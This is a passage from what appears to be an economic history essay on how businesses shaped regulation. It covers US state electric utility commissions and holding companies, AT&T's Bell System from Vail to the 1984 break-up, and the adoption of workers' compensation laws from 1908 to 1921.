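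The best-known finding on prices, and probably the most over-quoted, comes from Stigler and Friedland, who reported in 1962 that they had compared states with and without commissions and found no effect. Decades later, Friedland discovered that the paper had understated the effect of regulation on prices by a factor of about ten. *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson 2012) reports the correction and adds that the effect was still only marginally significant, so the data were too weak to show much either way. The economist Gregg Jarrell also pointed out that cities in states without a commission still controlled the companies through their franchises, which means the study was comparing two kinds of regulation.

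Jarrell's *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978) examined which states adopted commissions first. If the purpose was to restrain monopolists, the states with the highest prices should have gone first. Jarrell compared states whose regulation took effect between 1912 and 1917 with those that regulated later. In 1912, before the change, the early group had prices 46 per cent lower, gross profits 38 per cent lower and output 23 per cent higher. The states where competition was hurting companies most had adopted commissions first. After regulation, by Geddes's account of the study, average prices in the early states rose 25 per cent and profits rose 40 per cent.

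Jarrell's 25 per cent figure may mislead, because the average price of electricity across the country fell from 2.48 cents in 1912 to 1.97 cents in 1917, so customers in most places were paying less. Lyon and Wilson say instead that prices fell more slowly in the early states than elsewhere, which is probably a better description of his result. The early states also started with unusually low prices, which tend to move back towards the average whatever the government does. Some of the rise that Jarrell attributes to commissions might have come anyway, once price wars ended and one company had beaten or bought the others.

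A second group of scholars thinks that the commissions solved a real problem, which the invented company can illustrate. Its running costs are 2.25 cents a kilowatt-hour, and its generators and wires are no use anywhere else. If the city council forces the price down from 4.4 cents to 2.5, the company will keep operating because it would lose even more by closing. Economists call the difference between its revenue and its running costs, up to $860,000 a year, a quasi-rent. Councils could seize it through low rates, or aldermen could ask for a share of it, and investors who expect this will not build. Lyon and Wilson mention many stories of cities that threatened to license a rival unless the company paid a bribe.

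In *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities* (2008), Neufeld tested this idea by estimating what made a state more likely to adopt regulation in a given year. States with more generating capacity per person, and so more for corrupt officials to seize, adopted it earlier. He concluded that this pattern fits protection from corruption better than a scramble for monopoly profits. The economist Christopher Knittel found in 2006 that states with capacity shortages and few homes on the network also moved early, which suggests they hoped for more investment. According to Knowledge Problem's *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, Jarrell's account implies that organised companies gained at the expense of scattered customers and left the country poorer, while Neufeld's implies that everyone except the corrupt officials could gain.

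Bradley objects that if one company really can supply a city more cheaply than two, it can undercut any newcomer and doesn't need a law to keep newcomers out. Insull's demand for exclusivity therefore looks like an admission that rivals could beat him. Neufeld's account partly answers this objection, since even the cheapest supplier can be open to blackmail by a council that licenses a rival the city doesn't need. The answer is only partial because state control of franchises would have stopped the blackmail without a ban on genuine competitors.

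Higher prices fit both theories, so Lyon and Wilson looked at investment. Companies should have built more if commissions protected honest investors, and less if commissions protected monopolists, who would have sold less electricity at higher prices and needed fewer generators. The two economists used census figures for each state, taken every five years from 1902 to 1937, to measure how fast private companies added capacity. They allowed for the growth of cities and manufacturing, how heavily companies used their existing plant, and lasting differences between states.

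Private capacity grew more slowly under state regulation. Without regulation, it rose by about 120 per cent in an average five-year period, and in one version of Lyon and Wilson's analysis regulation cut that rate by roughly 51 percentage points. The effect was strongest where cities were growing fastest. They estimate that by 1937 the average regulated state would have had 75 per cent more capacity without state regulation. The figure is 195 per cent for California and 2 per cent for slow-growing New Hampshire. Lyon and Wilson concluded that the companies had captured their regulators.

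This is the best evidence for capture, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It is close to zero in the simplest analysis and becomes clear only when Lyon and Wilson control for fixed differences between states or for faster growth in some of them. By the 1930s nearly every state had a commission, so there were few unregulated states left to compare. A monopoly also needs less plant than several companies with duplicate generators, and Insull had offered to avoid that duplication. Lyon and Wilson counter that output grew more slowly too, though they admit that this fits poorly with Hausman and Neufeld's results.

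Both sides may be right, since legislators could have adopted commissions to stop corruption, as Neufeld argues, and still ended up with companies that charged more and built less. Cheaper turbines and longer transmission lines lowered prices everywhere, and the commissions' critics and defenders mostly disagree about how much of that saving customers would have received under the old system.

### What the commissions could not reach

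A state commission had no authority outside its state, and the utilities' owners were increasingly out of state. In the 1920s holding companies, which exist to own shares in other firms, bought electric utilities across the country, including many city-owned plants. Between 1923 and 1931 cities sold or shut down 1,210 municipal systems, 39 per cent of the total. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled almost three-quarters of the private industry.

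Holding companies were attractive because they gave control for very little money. Suppose an operating company has $100 million of plant, three-quarters of it paid for with bonds and non-voting shares. The voting shares are worth $25 million, and half of them, $12.5 million, are enough for control. A holding company buys that half and raises three-quarters of the price in the same way, so control of the holding company costs about $1.6 million. With one more layer, control costs under $200,000. But each holding company has to pay its own bondholders out of the dividends of the company below it, so a modest fall in the operating company's earnings can leave the top company with nothing.

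The state commission regulated only the operating company. That company's parent could charge it for engineering, management and construction, and those fees counted as running costs in step 1 of the calculation. A $100,000 management fee would have added a quarter of a cent to the invented company's price. A commission in Wisconsin had no power to inspect the books of a firm in New York or Delaware. In 1927 the Supreme Court limited state regulation further by ruling that Rhode Island could not set the price of power that a Providence company sold to a utility in Massachusetts, and no federal agency could set it either.

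The industry also tried to shape public opinion. When the Senate wanted to investigate in 1928, the utilities' allies had the inquiry sent to the Federal Trade Commission, which they expected to be gentler. But the commission's hearings went on for years and showed that the National Electric Light Association and its state committees had paid professors, pressed publishers to change schoolbooks that favoured public ownership, and supplied newspapers with free articles. Insull had set up the first state committee in Illinois in 1919. The association's director had told members not to worry about the cost, because the public would pay it. He was largely right under rate-of-return regulation, because advertising counted as an operating cost.

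In the late 1920s, Insull put two more holding companies on top of his existing ones to protect them from a rival investor, and borrowed against their shares, which then collapsed in the Depression. Middle West Utilities, the largest of his older holding companies, went into receivership in April 1932. Insull resigned from his companies that summer and left for Europe. He returned under arrest in 1934, stood trial for fraud and was acquitted. His Chicago operating company stayed solvent throughout, but shareholders in the holding companies above it lost their savings. Many were customers and employees to whom his companies had sold the stock. Platt (1991), in *The Electric City*, calls Insull one of the most influential Americans of the 1920s, and his fall made him a villain to the industry's opponents.

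Roosevelt's lawyers wrote the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, and the industry fought it. A Senate investigation found that one holding company had sent Congress telegrams in the names of people who had never agreed to them, including names taken from a telephone directory. The Act made holding companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, banned them from contributing to political campaigns, and limited most of them to a single connected system with no more than two layers above the operating companies. It also gave the Federal Power Commission control over wholesale sales of electricity between states. Congress left the exclusive territories and the state commissions in place, and it repealed the holding company provisions in 2005.

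Farms had gained very little from any of this. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten city homes had electricity, compared with about one in ten farms. The companies' exclusive territories often included the countryside, but they could refuse to build a line unless the farmers paid for it. At $2,000 a mile and three farms to the mile, a 7 per cent return on the line came to about $47 a farm each year, not counting fuel. Private companies knew how to serve farms but did not find it worth doing on a large scale. Insull's companies had lines in rural Lake County by 1912, and Platt reproduces a photograph of the model electric farm that one of them ran at Libertyville in 1928.

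Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935 to lend money for farm lines. A committee of utility executives assured the agency that very few farms needing power for major work lacked it. Most of the loans went to cooperatives formed by farmers, which built cheaper, lighter lines and used their members' labour. Some private companies then ran lines through the most profitable parts of a cooperative's area before it could build there, and farmers called these spite lines. By the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had electricity.

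## AT&T and universal telephone service, 1907–1984

Theodore Vail, who returned to the presidency of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) in 1907, wanted one company to run or control the whole country's telephone system, whereas Insull wanted a protected territory for each electric company. AT&T was the parent of the Bell System, the regional companies that had grown up under Alexander Graham Bell's patents. From 1907 to 1914 Vail campaigned for "one system, one policy, universal service" in AT&T's annual reports, which went to thousands of newspapers as well as to shareholders. In return for that control, he offered to let public commissions regulate AT&T's rates and service.

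### Two telephones on one desk

Bell's basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies entered the business, many of them in small towns that Bell had ignored. Yamaguchi's *ヴェイル時代のベル・システム*, a Japanese study of the Bell System under Vail, puts Bell's share of the country's telephones at 55.5 per cent in 1902 and 49.2 per cent in 1907, the year Vail took charge.

Where Bell and an independent company both had an exchange in the same town, they usually refused to connect them, so a customer of one could not call a customer of the other. Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, a history of this rivalry, estimates that between 1902 and 1910 more than 55 per cent of cities with over 5,000 people had two separate systems, known as dual service. About 13 per cent of users, mostly businesses, paid for both. In 1905 the Merchants' Association of New York opposed letting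 a second company into the city because it would mean "either half service or a double price".

The independents replied that customers were getting more for their money. In Indianapolis a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 other subscribers. After a rival entered, it could subscribe to both services for $94 and reach 21,000. AT&T's accounts show that its average revenue per subscriber in cities with competition fell from $71.17 in 1894 to $31.32 in 1909.

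Vail's main argument was that a telephone is worth more the more people it can reach. A single exchange with 2,000 subscribers can connect 1,999,000 different pairs of people. If the same subscribers are split evenly between two unconnected exchanges, the number of pairs drops to 999,000. But competition also brings in new subscribers, and if the total rises 41 per cent, to about 2,830, the two exchanges together connect as many pairs as the single one did. In the 1890s, when few people had a telephone and rival companies were racing to sign them up, competition probably increased the number of subscribers by well over 41 per cent. By 1907 the fastest growth was over and Vail's argument was getting stronger.

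Vail also argued that telephone companies could never compete in the ordinary sense, since each sold access to a different list of people. He thought connecting rival systems would be unfair because the smaller company would benefit from the larger one's investment. He concluded that monopoly was the only option left. He knew that many people feared monopoly prices, so he accepted public control, provided it was independent and fair and allowed investors a reasonable return. In the 1910 report, which Mises Wire quotes, he wrote that "effective, aggressive competition, and regulation and control are inconsistent with each other". A newspaper article headed *For Public Control* reported his view that regulation had come to stay, and added that nobody in financial circles had expected him to be so frank.

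### How Bell gained ground before any law changed

Without waiting for Congress, Vail offered easier terms for connecting to Bell's long-distance lines to independent companies in places where Bell had no exchange. More than half of the independents' telephones were in such places. The share of these telephones that could reach the Bell System rose from a quarter in January 1907 to 89 per cent in January 1914. The independents that competed with Bell lost the connections they needed to build a rival national network. In Ohio, Bell cut its long-distance prices to hurt its strongest competitor, the United States Telephone Company. Traffic at Bell's local company rose 53 per cent while its revenue fell only 12 per cent, and the rival's owners eventually sold out.

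Bell also bought competing exchanges. In 1907, 59 per cent of the larger places it served had a rival exchange, and by October 1913 only 37 per cent did.

Bell still refused to connect with its remaining rivals, which inconvenienced customers. The Hotel Oregon in Portland had the independent company's telephones in its 400 rooms and 45 Bell telephones in its public areas. Guests had to walk to the lobby to call a Bell subscriber, although the two switchboards stood in the same room. The independent was willing to connect them, but Bell suggested installing a second telephone in every bedroom. The state commission ordered a connection, at three and a half cents a call. In 1912 the head of Bell's company in Kentucky wrote privately that both systems there would have to continue "until the people there get tired of two systems" and agree to a merger and higher rates.

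Mueller emphasizes letters like this one. Bell presented itself as the company that would unite the country's telephones, but it withheld connections between networks as a bargaining tool until it could have a monopoly. Until about 1910, however, the independents were no more eager than Bell to connect with a rival.

### The Kingsbury Commitment, term by term

By late 1913 Vail's purchases had led to a federal antitrust suit in the Pacific Northwest, and the Justice Department had told AT&T it would treat a planned merger in Ohio as illegal. Postmaster General Albert Burleson was working with two congressmen on a bill to nationalise the long-distance lines. On 19 December AT&T's vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, sent the Attorney General a letter making three promises. Because AT&T made them under these threats, the promises are a clear case of strategic accommodation. President Wilson wrote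 the same day that he was glad to see the company "volunteer to adjust the business to the conditions of competition" (*Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, 1913).

AT&T promised to sell its controlling stake in Western Union, the country's largest telegraph company, and did so. The stake was about 30 per cent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition*, and AT&T had bought it in 1909. The sale helped Postal Telegraph, a smaller telegraph company whose supporters had complained that Bell favoured Western Union when subscribers rang to send a telegram. It did nothing for rival telephone companies, and it ended some savings from running telegraph and telephone over the same wires.

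AT&T also promised to stop buying competing telephone companies. According to Broadband Breakfast, the promise applied only when the Interstate Commerce Commission objected, but Mueller treats it as a general ban. AT&T's later conduct fits Mueller's account better, because the company asked the Attorney General for permission each time. The ban protected 1,234 towns where Bell faced an independent, but in practice it lasted about four years. The Justice Department indicated that it would not object if Bell and an independent swapped territories and each kept roughly the same number of telephones. These swaps preserved the independents' share of the national total but ended competition in every town they covered.

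The last promise, and the best known, was to open Bell's long-distance lines to independent exchanges. The conditions made it nearly worthless:

- The two exchanges had to be more than fifty miles apart, when about 95 per cent of calls were shorter than that.
- The independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and could not use other independents' long-distance lines for the rest of the route.
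- Its customers paid the normal charge plus ten cents a call, two or three times the surcharge that state commissions usually set.
- They could call Bell subscribers, but Bell subscribers could not call them.

Mueller found no sizeable independent that used the offer. The number of independent telephones connected to Bell rose by only 4 per cent between 1914 and 1915 and by 3 per cent the following year. The trade called the terms absurd, but most independents still celebrated the letter because they expected to negotiate better ones. The president of the independent company in Buffalo tried to do so in October 1914, but Kingsbury made no concessions.

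### From swaps to the Willis–Graham Act

By 1916 Bell had nearly three subscribers in Buffalo for every one the independent company had, and new customers were choosing the larger network. The independent's president, until then a leading advocate of competition, asked the Attorney General to let the companies unify service by swapping territory. Bell took Buffalo, and the independent took Rochester and Jamestown. Buffalo's Chamber of Commerce approved new rates that probably saved money for medium-sized businesses, which no longer needed two subscriptions. The telegraph company Postal, a heavy telephone user, protested that its bill would triple. Households on four-party lines still paid $24 a year, but that now covered only 600 calls, and a line that made four calls a day would have owed about $33 more.

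In Los Angeles the two systems were almost equal in size. A city engineer, James Barker, estimated in April 1914 that a central switching office to link them would cost $400,000 to build and at least $500,000 a year to run, about a third of both companies' revenue. He recommended a merger. Mueller says this report ruled out compulsory connection, but in June 1915 voters backed compulsory connection by 63,194 to 14,921. The city then refused to renew Bell's franchise, which pushed the companies to combine, and a Bell-owned monopoly opened in May 1917. The merger gave the public the single network it wanted, but most of those voters had not asked for a single owner.

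Interconnection was thus a real alternative, with votes in its favor and several state commissions willing to order it. It is hard to say whether it would have worked in a big city. Janesville, Wisconsin, tried it on a small scale, and the two companies' market shares stabilized, but the companies eventually merged.

The Post Office ran the telephone system for a year during the First World War. After the war, about a thousand places still had competing exchanges. The Kingsbury promise and the antitrust laws restricted further mergers until 1921, when Congress passed the Willis–Graham Act, which allowed competing telephone companies to combine if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. Bell and the independents lobbied for the act together. Representative William Graham of Illinois, who sponsored it in the House, said that one system was better for a community "even though it may be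 at an advanced rate". Large mergers followed in Ohio, Kentucky and elsewhere, and competing exchanges were gone by the mid-1920s.

State commissions kept newcomers out. Ohio's commission had already refused in 1912 to let a company build a second system in the village of New Washington, although the company offered lower rates and had the village's support. Stigler's prediction about control of entry fits this case well, but so does the simpler explanation that the commissioners believed in monopoly. Many independents also survived as monopolists in their own towns and, unlike the small meat packers, were parties to the bargain.

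### What "universal service" first meant

In later decades AT&T's defenders said the monopoly had put a telephone in every home, as Vail and Congress had intended. Mueller calls this a myth. In his reading, Vail's "universal service" meant that everyone with a telephone could reach everyone else with one. It was a slogan against dual service, and it did not commit AT&T to subsidizing people who could not afford a line. The phrase does not appear in the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and was later cited by AT&T's supporters as the source of the policy. The Act covered only interstate service, and fewer than 2 per cent of calls then crossed a state line.

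The reading is convincing on the main point, though Mueller overstates it slightly. He says the closest Vail came to promising service for all was a vague remark in 1910 that "some sort of a connection" should be within everyone's reach. But in the report for 1909, Vail also wrote that a complete system must cover some territory that might never pay, at the expense of the whole. In 1907 he had argued that rates should be set to attract as many subscribers as possible. He thought wide coverage made the network more valuable, which was a reason to extend service even though it was not a duty to the poor.

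Household figures help test what the monopoly achieved. For 1965 and 1970, the table uses Mueller's shares, which are five percentage points lower than the FCC's because the FCC's method probably counted too many homes.

| | Households with a telephone | Average monthly charge for a home line, in 1980 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 30% | No figure |
| 1965 | 80% | $14.70 |
| 1970 | 87% | $12.14 |
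| Early 1980s | 92% | $8.60 (1980) |

The subsidy from long-distance callers to local customers came late. Regulators assigned less than 3 per cent of the cost of local lines and equipment to interstate calls in 1950, and 7 per cent by 1965. They then raised the share steeply, above all in 1970, with a formula that in effect counted each long-distance minute about three times. The real price of a home line was higher in 1955 than in 1950, but it fell by two-fifths between 1965 and 1980. Four homes in five already had a telephone when the subsidy became large, so it can account for at most 12 of the 62 percentage points by which the share of homes with a telephone rose after 1920. However, the last homes to connect were probably among the poorest and may have needed the subsidy most.

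These numbers give less support to Mueller's larger claim that competition did more than regulated monopoly to spread the telephone. Two-thirds of the homes that had a telephone in the early 1980s got it after dual service ended. Mueller attributes most of that growth to rising incomes, probably correctly, but incomes also rose during the years of competition.

Mueller's evidence on geography is better. By 1917 AT&T counted 19,550 places with an exchange, and the number hardly changed afterwards. In 1920, 39 per cent of farms had a telephone, a higher share than among all households. Electricity had reached far fewer farms even by the mid-1930s. Competition was only part of the reason farms had telephones. The share of farms with one ranged from 86 per cent in Iowa to 6 per cent in South Carolina, and by Mueller's own calculation the independents' market share explains about 13 per cent of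 the variation between states, less than half as much as the value of farms does.

AT&T's president gave state regulators the company's account in 1927. In *Speech by Walter S. Gifford*, he pointed out that the country had gone from about 6 million partly connected telephones in 1907 to more than 18 million, nearly all of which could reach one another. This wider connection was a real gain, and Vail had promised it.

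### Equipment, patents and the 1956 decree

Vail's offer left telephone equipment out of public discussion. Bell bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. From 1907 Western Electric sold telephones to independent companies, but Bell companies did not buy from the independents' suppliers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *One Policy, One System, Universal Service*, a free-market critique, notes that AT&T came to own the telephones in people's homes as well as the wires. AT&T's tariffs, the terms of service it filed with regulators, forbade customers to attach anything it had not supplied.

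AT&T applied the ban on outside devices even to the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear. Regulators had enforced the ban for decades on the argument that outside devices might harm the network, though the cup posed little such risk. The FCC sided with AT&T, but a federal appeals court overruled the commission in 1956. In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban in a case about the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to the telephone network. Other manufacturers could sell equipment to telephone customers on a large scale only after that decision.

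The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1949 for shutting other firms out of the equipment market. The case ended in a consent decree in January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of unregulated businesses and license all its existing patents without royalties, including those that had nothing to do with telephones.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) used the decree to measure how a dominant firm's patents affect other inventors. It compared later patents' citations to Bell's patents with their citations to comparable patents belonging to other owners, which the decree did not cover. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same path, the difference after 1956 is the effect of free licensing. Watzinger and colleagues' 2017 working paper estimated that free licensing increased follow-on inventions, as measured by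 these citations, by 17 per cent. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

Citations are an imperfect measure, because a patent can earn many of them without leading to a useful product, and the 17 per cent increase covers only work that built on Bell's patents, not American invention as a whole. Free patents produced a lasting increase only outside telecommunications, in markets that Bell did not control. A small firm with a better telephone switch could now use Bell's patents for free, but Bell, the largest buyer of switches, still bought them from Western Electric.

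### The break-up, and what the bargain was worth

Regulation restrained AT&T in some ways, but the regulatory commissions took its monopoly for granted and defended it for years. Before 1934 federal control was nominal because the Interstate Commerce Commission lacked the money to exercise it. A lawyer for a House committee called the company "more powerful and skilled than any State government with which it has to deal". The FCC then won a series of cuts in long-distance rates between 1935 and 1945.

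By the 1970s new firms such as MCI were offering cheaper long-distance service, partly because, unlike AT&T, they did not have to support local lines. AT&T's chief executive, John DeButts, appealed to state regulators in 1973 to resist competition, and in 1976 the company proposed a law, much as Vail had. The bill declared that a unified network was essential to universal service. Mueller traces the myth about the 1934 Act to this campaign. Congress did not pass the bill. The Justice Department had filed another antitrust suit in 1974, and under the settlement AT&T gave up its local companies on 1 January 1984. They became seven regional firms, each still largely a monopoly in its own territory, while AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric and its research laboratories.

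Vail's bargain gave the public a single network at least a decade sooner than competition alone was likely to. People who had paid for two telephones saved money. In exchange, the public lost low rates in the cities where Bell had faced a rival, any choice of equipment until 1968, and whatever telephone makers outside Bell would have invented. The country's wide coverage owed a good deal to growth before the bargain, and most of the later spread into homes was due to prosperity.

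Free patents and the separation of the local companies from AT&T's long-distance business depended on antitrust action, but the gain from connection did not. Customers got a choice of equipment because a court overruled the FCC and the FCC later changed its mind. Competition in long distance began before the 1974 suit, when the FCC gradually opened that market. AT&T resisted all of this. If Barker's estimate for Los Angeles was about right, the bargain was therefore good mainly in the years when linking rival networks was expensive, and no one had arranged to review it when the cost fell. MCI's calls reached their destinations over Bell's local lines, so by the 1970s competing companies were sharing a network in the way that Vail had told shareholders would amount to confiscation.

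## Employers and workers' compensation laws, 1908–1921

Workers' compensation laws are probably the strongest case for the view that a reform business wants can also serve other people. These laws make employers pay set benefits to anyone injured on the job, whoever was at fault, and in return workers give up the right to sue. Congress covered federal employees in 1908. By 1921, 42 of the 48 states had a law in force for private employers.

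### Suing the employer

Under the older system, which Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, a chapter of their book *A Prelude to the Welfare State*, reconstruct from state surveys, an injured worker had to prove that the employer had been negligent. That meant showing a failure to take due care over such things as safe equipment, competent co-workers and warnings. Even a negligent employer could avoid paying by using any of three defences from the common law, the body of rules that judges had built up case by case:

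- *Assumption of risk.* The worker had accepted the ordinary dangers of the trade, so a steeplejack who fell off a steeple would probably get nothing.
- *Fellow servant.* Another worker had caused the accident, for instance by propping a mine roof badly.
- *Contributory negligence.* The worker had also been careless, like a motorman who took a bend too fast.

Anyone who got past all three could claim lost earnings, medical costs and damages for pain. But a final judgment could take four years, and the witnesses often worked for the defendant, so most people settled. In Minnesota, 89 per cent of fatal cases never went through the courts.

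The surveys, made between about 1906 and 1918, recorded what the families of men killed at work had received. The share who got nothing from the employer ranged from 22 per cent in Minnesota to 61 per cent in Illinois. The average payment, including families who got nothing, was a little over half a year's earnings. The wages the man would have earned had he lived were worth ten to twenty years' earnings. In a Pennsylvania sample from 1914, two-thirds of the families spent more because of the accident than the employer paid them.

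Even if the courts followed their own rules, a system based on fault would leave many families with nothing, because investigators blamed the employer for from under 1 per cent to 48 per cent of accidents, depending on the survey. The small payments are harder to defend. A company that paid because it was at fault owed far more than a year's wages, yet in three of four samples fewer than one family in a hundred received more than four years' wages. Fishback and Kantor compare the system to a lottery.

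### The exchange

New Jersey's law of 1911 became a model for other states. It gave a widow with children 45 per cent of her husband's wage for up to 300 weeks, plus $100 for the funeral. At the average wage of $14.83 a week, that came to $6.67 a week for nearly six years. As a lump sum, this was worth about $1,840, or roughly two and a half years' earnings. In other states the lump-sum value ranged from two to eight years' earnings. Injured workers who survived usually got up to two-thirds of their wages, after a waiting period of three days to two weeks.

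In return, workers lost the chance of a large jury award, though few had ever had much chance of one. Fishback and Kantor estimate that about 3 per cent of bereaved families in Illinois and Pennsylvania, and at most 15.5 per cent in Minnesota, would have done better under the old system.

Employers could not make this exchange privately. Courts generally refused to enforce contracts that waived a worker's right to sue before an accident, and 28 states had written that rule into statute, though many of those laws covered only railroads. A company could still set up a relief fund, but it would then pay the many workers who had no case and still face lawsuits from those who had a good one. New Hampshire's 1911 law had the same flaw because it let workers choose between benefits and a lawsuit after they were hurt, and only nineteen employers joined. As in Stigler's theory, employers needed the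 state's power to compel, in this case to make workers' promises not to sue binding.

### Why employers wanted a law by 1910

Unions had spent two decades asking legislatures to weaken the three defences, and after 1900 they began to succeed. Fishback and Kantor's *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (2000) collects evidence of how this affected employers.

| | 1900 | 1911 |
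|---|---|---|
| States with laws limiting employers' defences outside the railroads | 7 | 23 |
| Workplace accident cases in state supreme courts, excluding train accidents | 154 | 490 |
| Liability and accident insurance premiums, in 1967 dollars | $63.7 million | $225.3 million |

Some of the growth in premiums came from employers buying more cover, but rates also rose. In Washington State, where judges had all but abolished assumption of risk, the rate for a new model plant with every safety device went from 45 cents to $1.50 per $100 of payroll. An executive of the insurer Aetna said premiums in Ohio rose by 100 to 500 per cent after the state limited employers' legal defences in 1910. Compensation paid to married men in the Cleveland area rose by only about 16 per cent.

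The National Civic Federation spent much of its time from 1908 to 1910 developing and promoting a compensation bill. The National Association of Manufacturers, which fought the Federation over unions, was still asking its members to insure workers voluntarily in 1910, but it endorsed compensation laws in 1911. The American Federation of Labor had wanted to remove employers' legal defences and let workers sue. But the new liability laws still left many injured workers with nothing, while lawyers and insurers took a large part of the money, and in 1909 it endorsed compensation.

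Insurers had their own reasons to support compensation laws. They sold few accident policies to individual workers because they could not tell which workers were careful. A law that made employers cover all their workers solved that problem. Their premiums from workers' compensation rose from nothing in 1911 to $114 million in 1920, nearly three times what Fishback and Kantor estimate they lost in liability business.

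Historians disagree about what employers wanted. Weinstein thought they wanted to undercut the growth of unions, while Roy Lubove thought they wanted to escape hostile courts and legislatures. In *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States, 1900–1930* (1998) and their later book, Fishback and Kantor tested which conditions predicted adoption. They estimated how much each condition changed the chance that a state would pass a compensation law in a year when its legislature met, holding the others constant. A law limiting employers' defences raised that chance by 7.9 percentage points. More accident cases in the state supreme court and higher liability premiums also raised it. A more dangerous mix of industries and neighbouring states that had already adopted made little difference.

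This favours Lubove, since employers acted where lawsuits were becoming expensive, not just where work was dangerous. But union strength was the strongest predictor. That could fit Weinstein's view that employers feared unions, but unions were also campaigning for the laws, and a state-level comparison cannot separate the two explanations. There were only 48 states, and those with strong unions also tended to have large factories and liability laws.

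States that adopted the laws early also had a larger share of their manufacturing workers in big plants. In states that acted before 1913, 29.5 per cent of these workers were in establishments of over 500 people, compared with 17.9 per cent in states that waited until after 1916. Fishback and Kantor suggest that large firms may have expected the laws to raise costs more for small rivals. If so, the advantage was limited, because most states exempted the smallest firms, typically those with fewer than five workers. Farmers were also exempt, which left out a large group of workers. In an overview of the programme, Fishback estimates that compensation laws covered about three-quarters of the country's wages in 1940.

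### Who set the terms

Most states began with a commission that included both employers and unions. Illinois's had six members from each side, and its bill resembled the model bill of the National Association of Manufacturers. According to *The Political Process of Adopting Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000), the Chicago Federation of Labor thought the benefits were meagre compared with what juries could award. Its three representatives resigned, and it sponsored a rival bill to abolish employers' defences in injury suits. In 1911 the legislature passed both bills and left the choice to the governor, who signed the compensation law and vetoed the federation's bill, the harsher alternative for employers.

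The Illinois Manufacturers' Association had asked the governor to veto both bills because it thought the compensation benefits were too high.

Ohio's employers wanted workers to pay a quarter of the insurance premiums and to lose the right to sue. The state's unions wanted employers to pay the full premiums and workers to be able to choose after an accident whether to sue. The unions' version passed the Senate by 26 to 1. Governor Judson Harmon threatened to veto it, then worked out a compromise with a House committee. Employers would pay 90 per cent of the premiums, and a worker could sue only if the employer had broken a law on guarding machinery or had caused the injury wilfully. An employer who refused to join lost all three defences. Within a few years employers had agreed to pay the full premiums.

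New York passed a compulsory law for dangerous work in 1910, but a court struck it down the next year as a taking of employers' property without due process. To avoid this problem, most states made their laws formally voluntary, but employers who stayed out lost their defences against accident suits. Missouri's voters rejected compensation in three ballots before accepting it in 1926. Lawyers who made their living from accident suits helped to delay it.

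### What workers gained and what they paid for it

Benefits rose under workers' compensation. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) compares the two systems using records from three states. New York's 1914 law paid injured workers at least 1.75 times as much as the old system had, and about 2.5 times as much after adjusting for unreported accidents. In Wisconsin, payments to workers rose from about 25 cents per $100 of wages in 1906 to 82 cents in 1913. At one coal company in Virginia, which had one of the least generous laws, they rose from 97 cents to $1.70.

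These figures measure what employers paid after accidents. To find out who bore the cost, Fishback and Kantor studied wages in work first published as *Did Workers Pay for the Passage of Workers' Compensation Laws?* (1994). They collected wage records for coal miners in 23 states, lumber workers in 23 states, and unionised building workers in 77 cities, and tested whether wages fell as expected benefits rose, after allowing for product prices, skill and national trends. Expected benefits are the payment for each kind of accident multiplied by the chance of having it.

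Suppose a law raises an invented worker's expected benefits by $7 a year. The insurer adds its overheads, so the employer pays about $11.70. The estimates imply the following:

- In coal, pay fell by $1.72 for each extra dollar of expected benefits. The worker loses $12.04 in wages, which covers the whole premium.
- In lumber the figure was $1.04. The worker loses $7.28 and the employer bears the remaining $4.40 or so.
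- In the building trades, pay did not fall, and the employer bears it all.

The difference between union and non-union workers also appears within coal mining, where pay fell by an estimated $2.68 for each dollar of benefits in districts without a union and by 44 cents in fully unionised ones. But this result depends on the form of the wage equation. When Fishback and Kantor use another standard form, the union figure rises to $2.80, slightly above the non-union one. They suspect that the war distorted the membership records, and the gap does return when they end the data in 1915, though it is small in the second form. The building-trades evidence is limited because it ends in 1913, when the oldest laws were about two years old and many contracts had yet to come up for renewal.

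About nine in ten workers did not belong to a union. If miners and lumber workers were typical, most workers paid for much of their own compensation, and employers gave up far less than the size of the benefits suggests.

Fishback and Kantor think workers gained anyway, because they could not have bought the same protection themselves. Only one household in ten in a federal survey of 1917–19 had accident insurance. Aetna would insure a doctor against accidental death for up to $10,000, but some coal miners for no more than $250. Families relied on savings, which take years to build up and so gave little protection against an early injury. Fishback and Kantor compared 7,475 households and found that a worker in Maryland, which had a compensation law, would save $13 to $18 less than a similar worker in neighbouring Virginia, which did not yet have one. That was around a fifth of average savings.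 Their model predicts that families who already had all the insurance they wanted would treat higher benefits as extra income and save more, so the lower saving suggests that workers had been short of insurance. The survey did not follow the same families before and after a law, but the result held when they left out the states without laws.

One Washington employer said in 1911 that a proposed charge of two cents a day would come out of the worker's pay by "necessary reduction of wage scale". Mark Aldrich, reviewing Fishback and Kantor's book in Social History Portal's *Origins of Workers' Compensation*, objected that they sometimes write as if people at the time had read modern statistical results, when neither employers nor unions could have known how large the wage reductions would be. He is right about that, and the lawsuits are enough to explain what employers did.

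### Accidents

Reformers expected the laws to make work safer. Insurers charged dangerous workplaces more, so an employer could save money by fitting guards to machines. But a worker with guaranteed benefits has slightly less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard.

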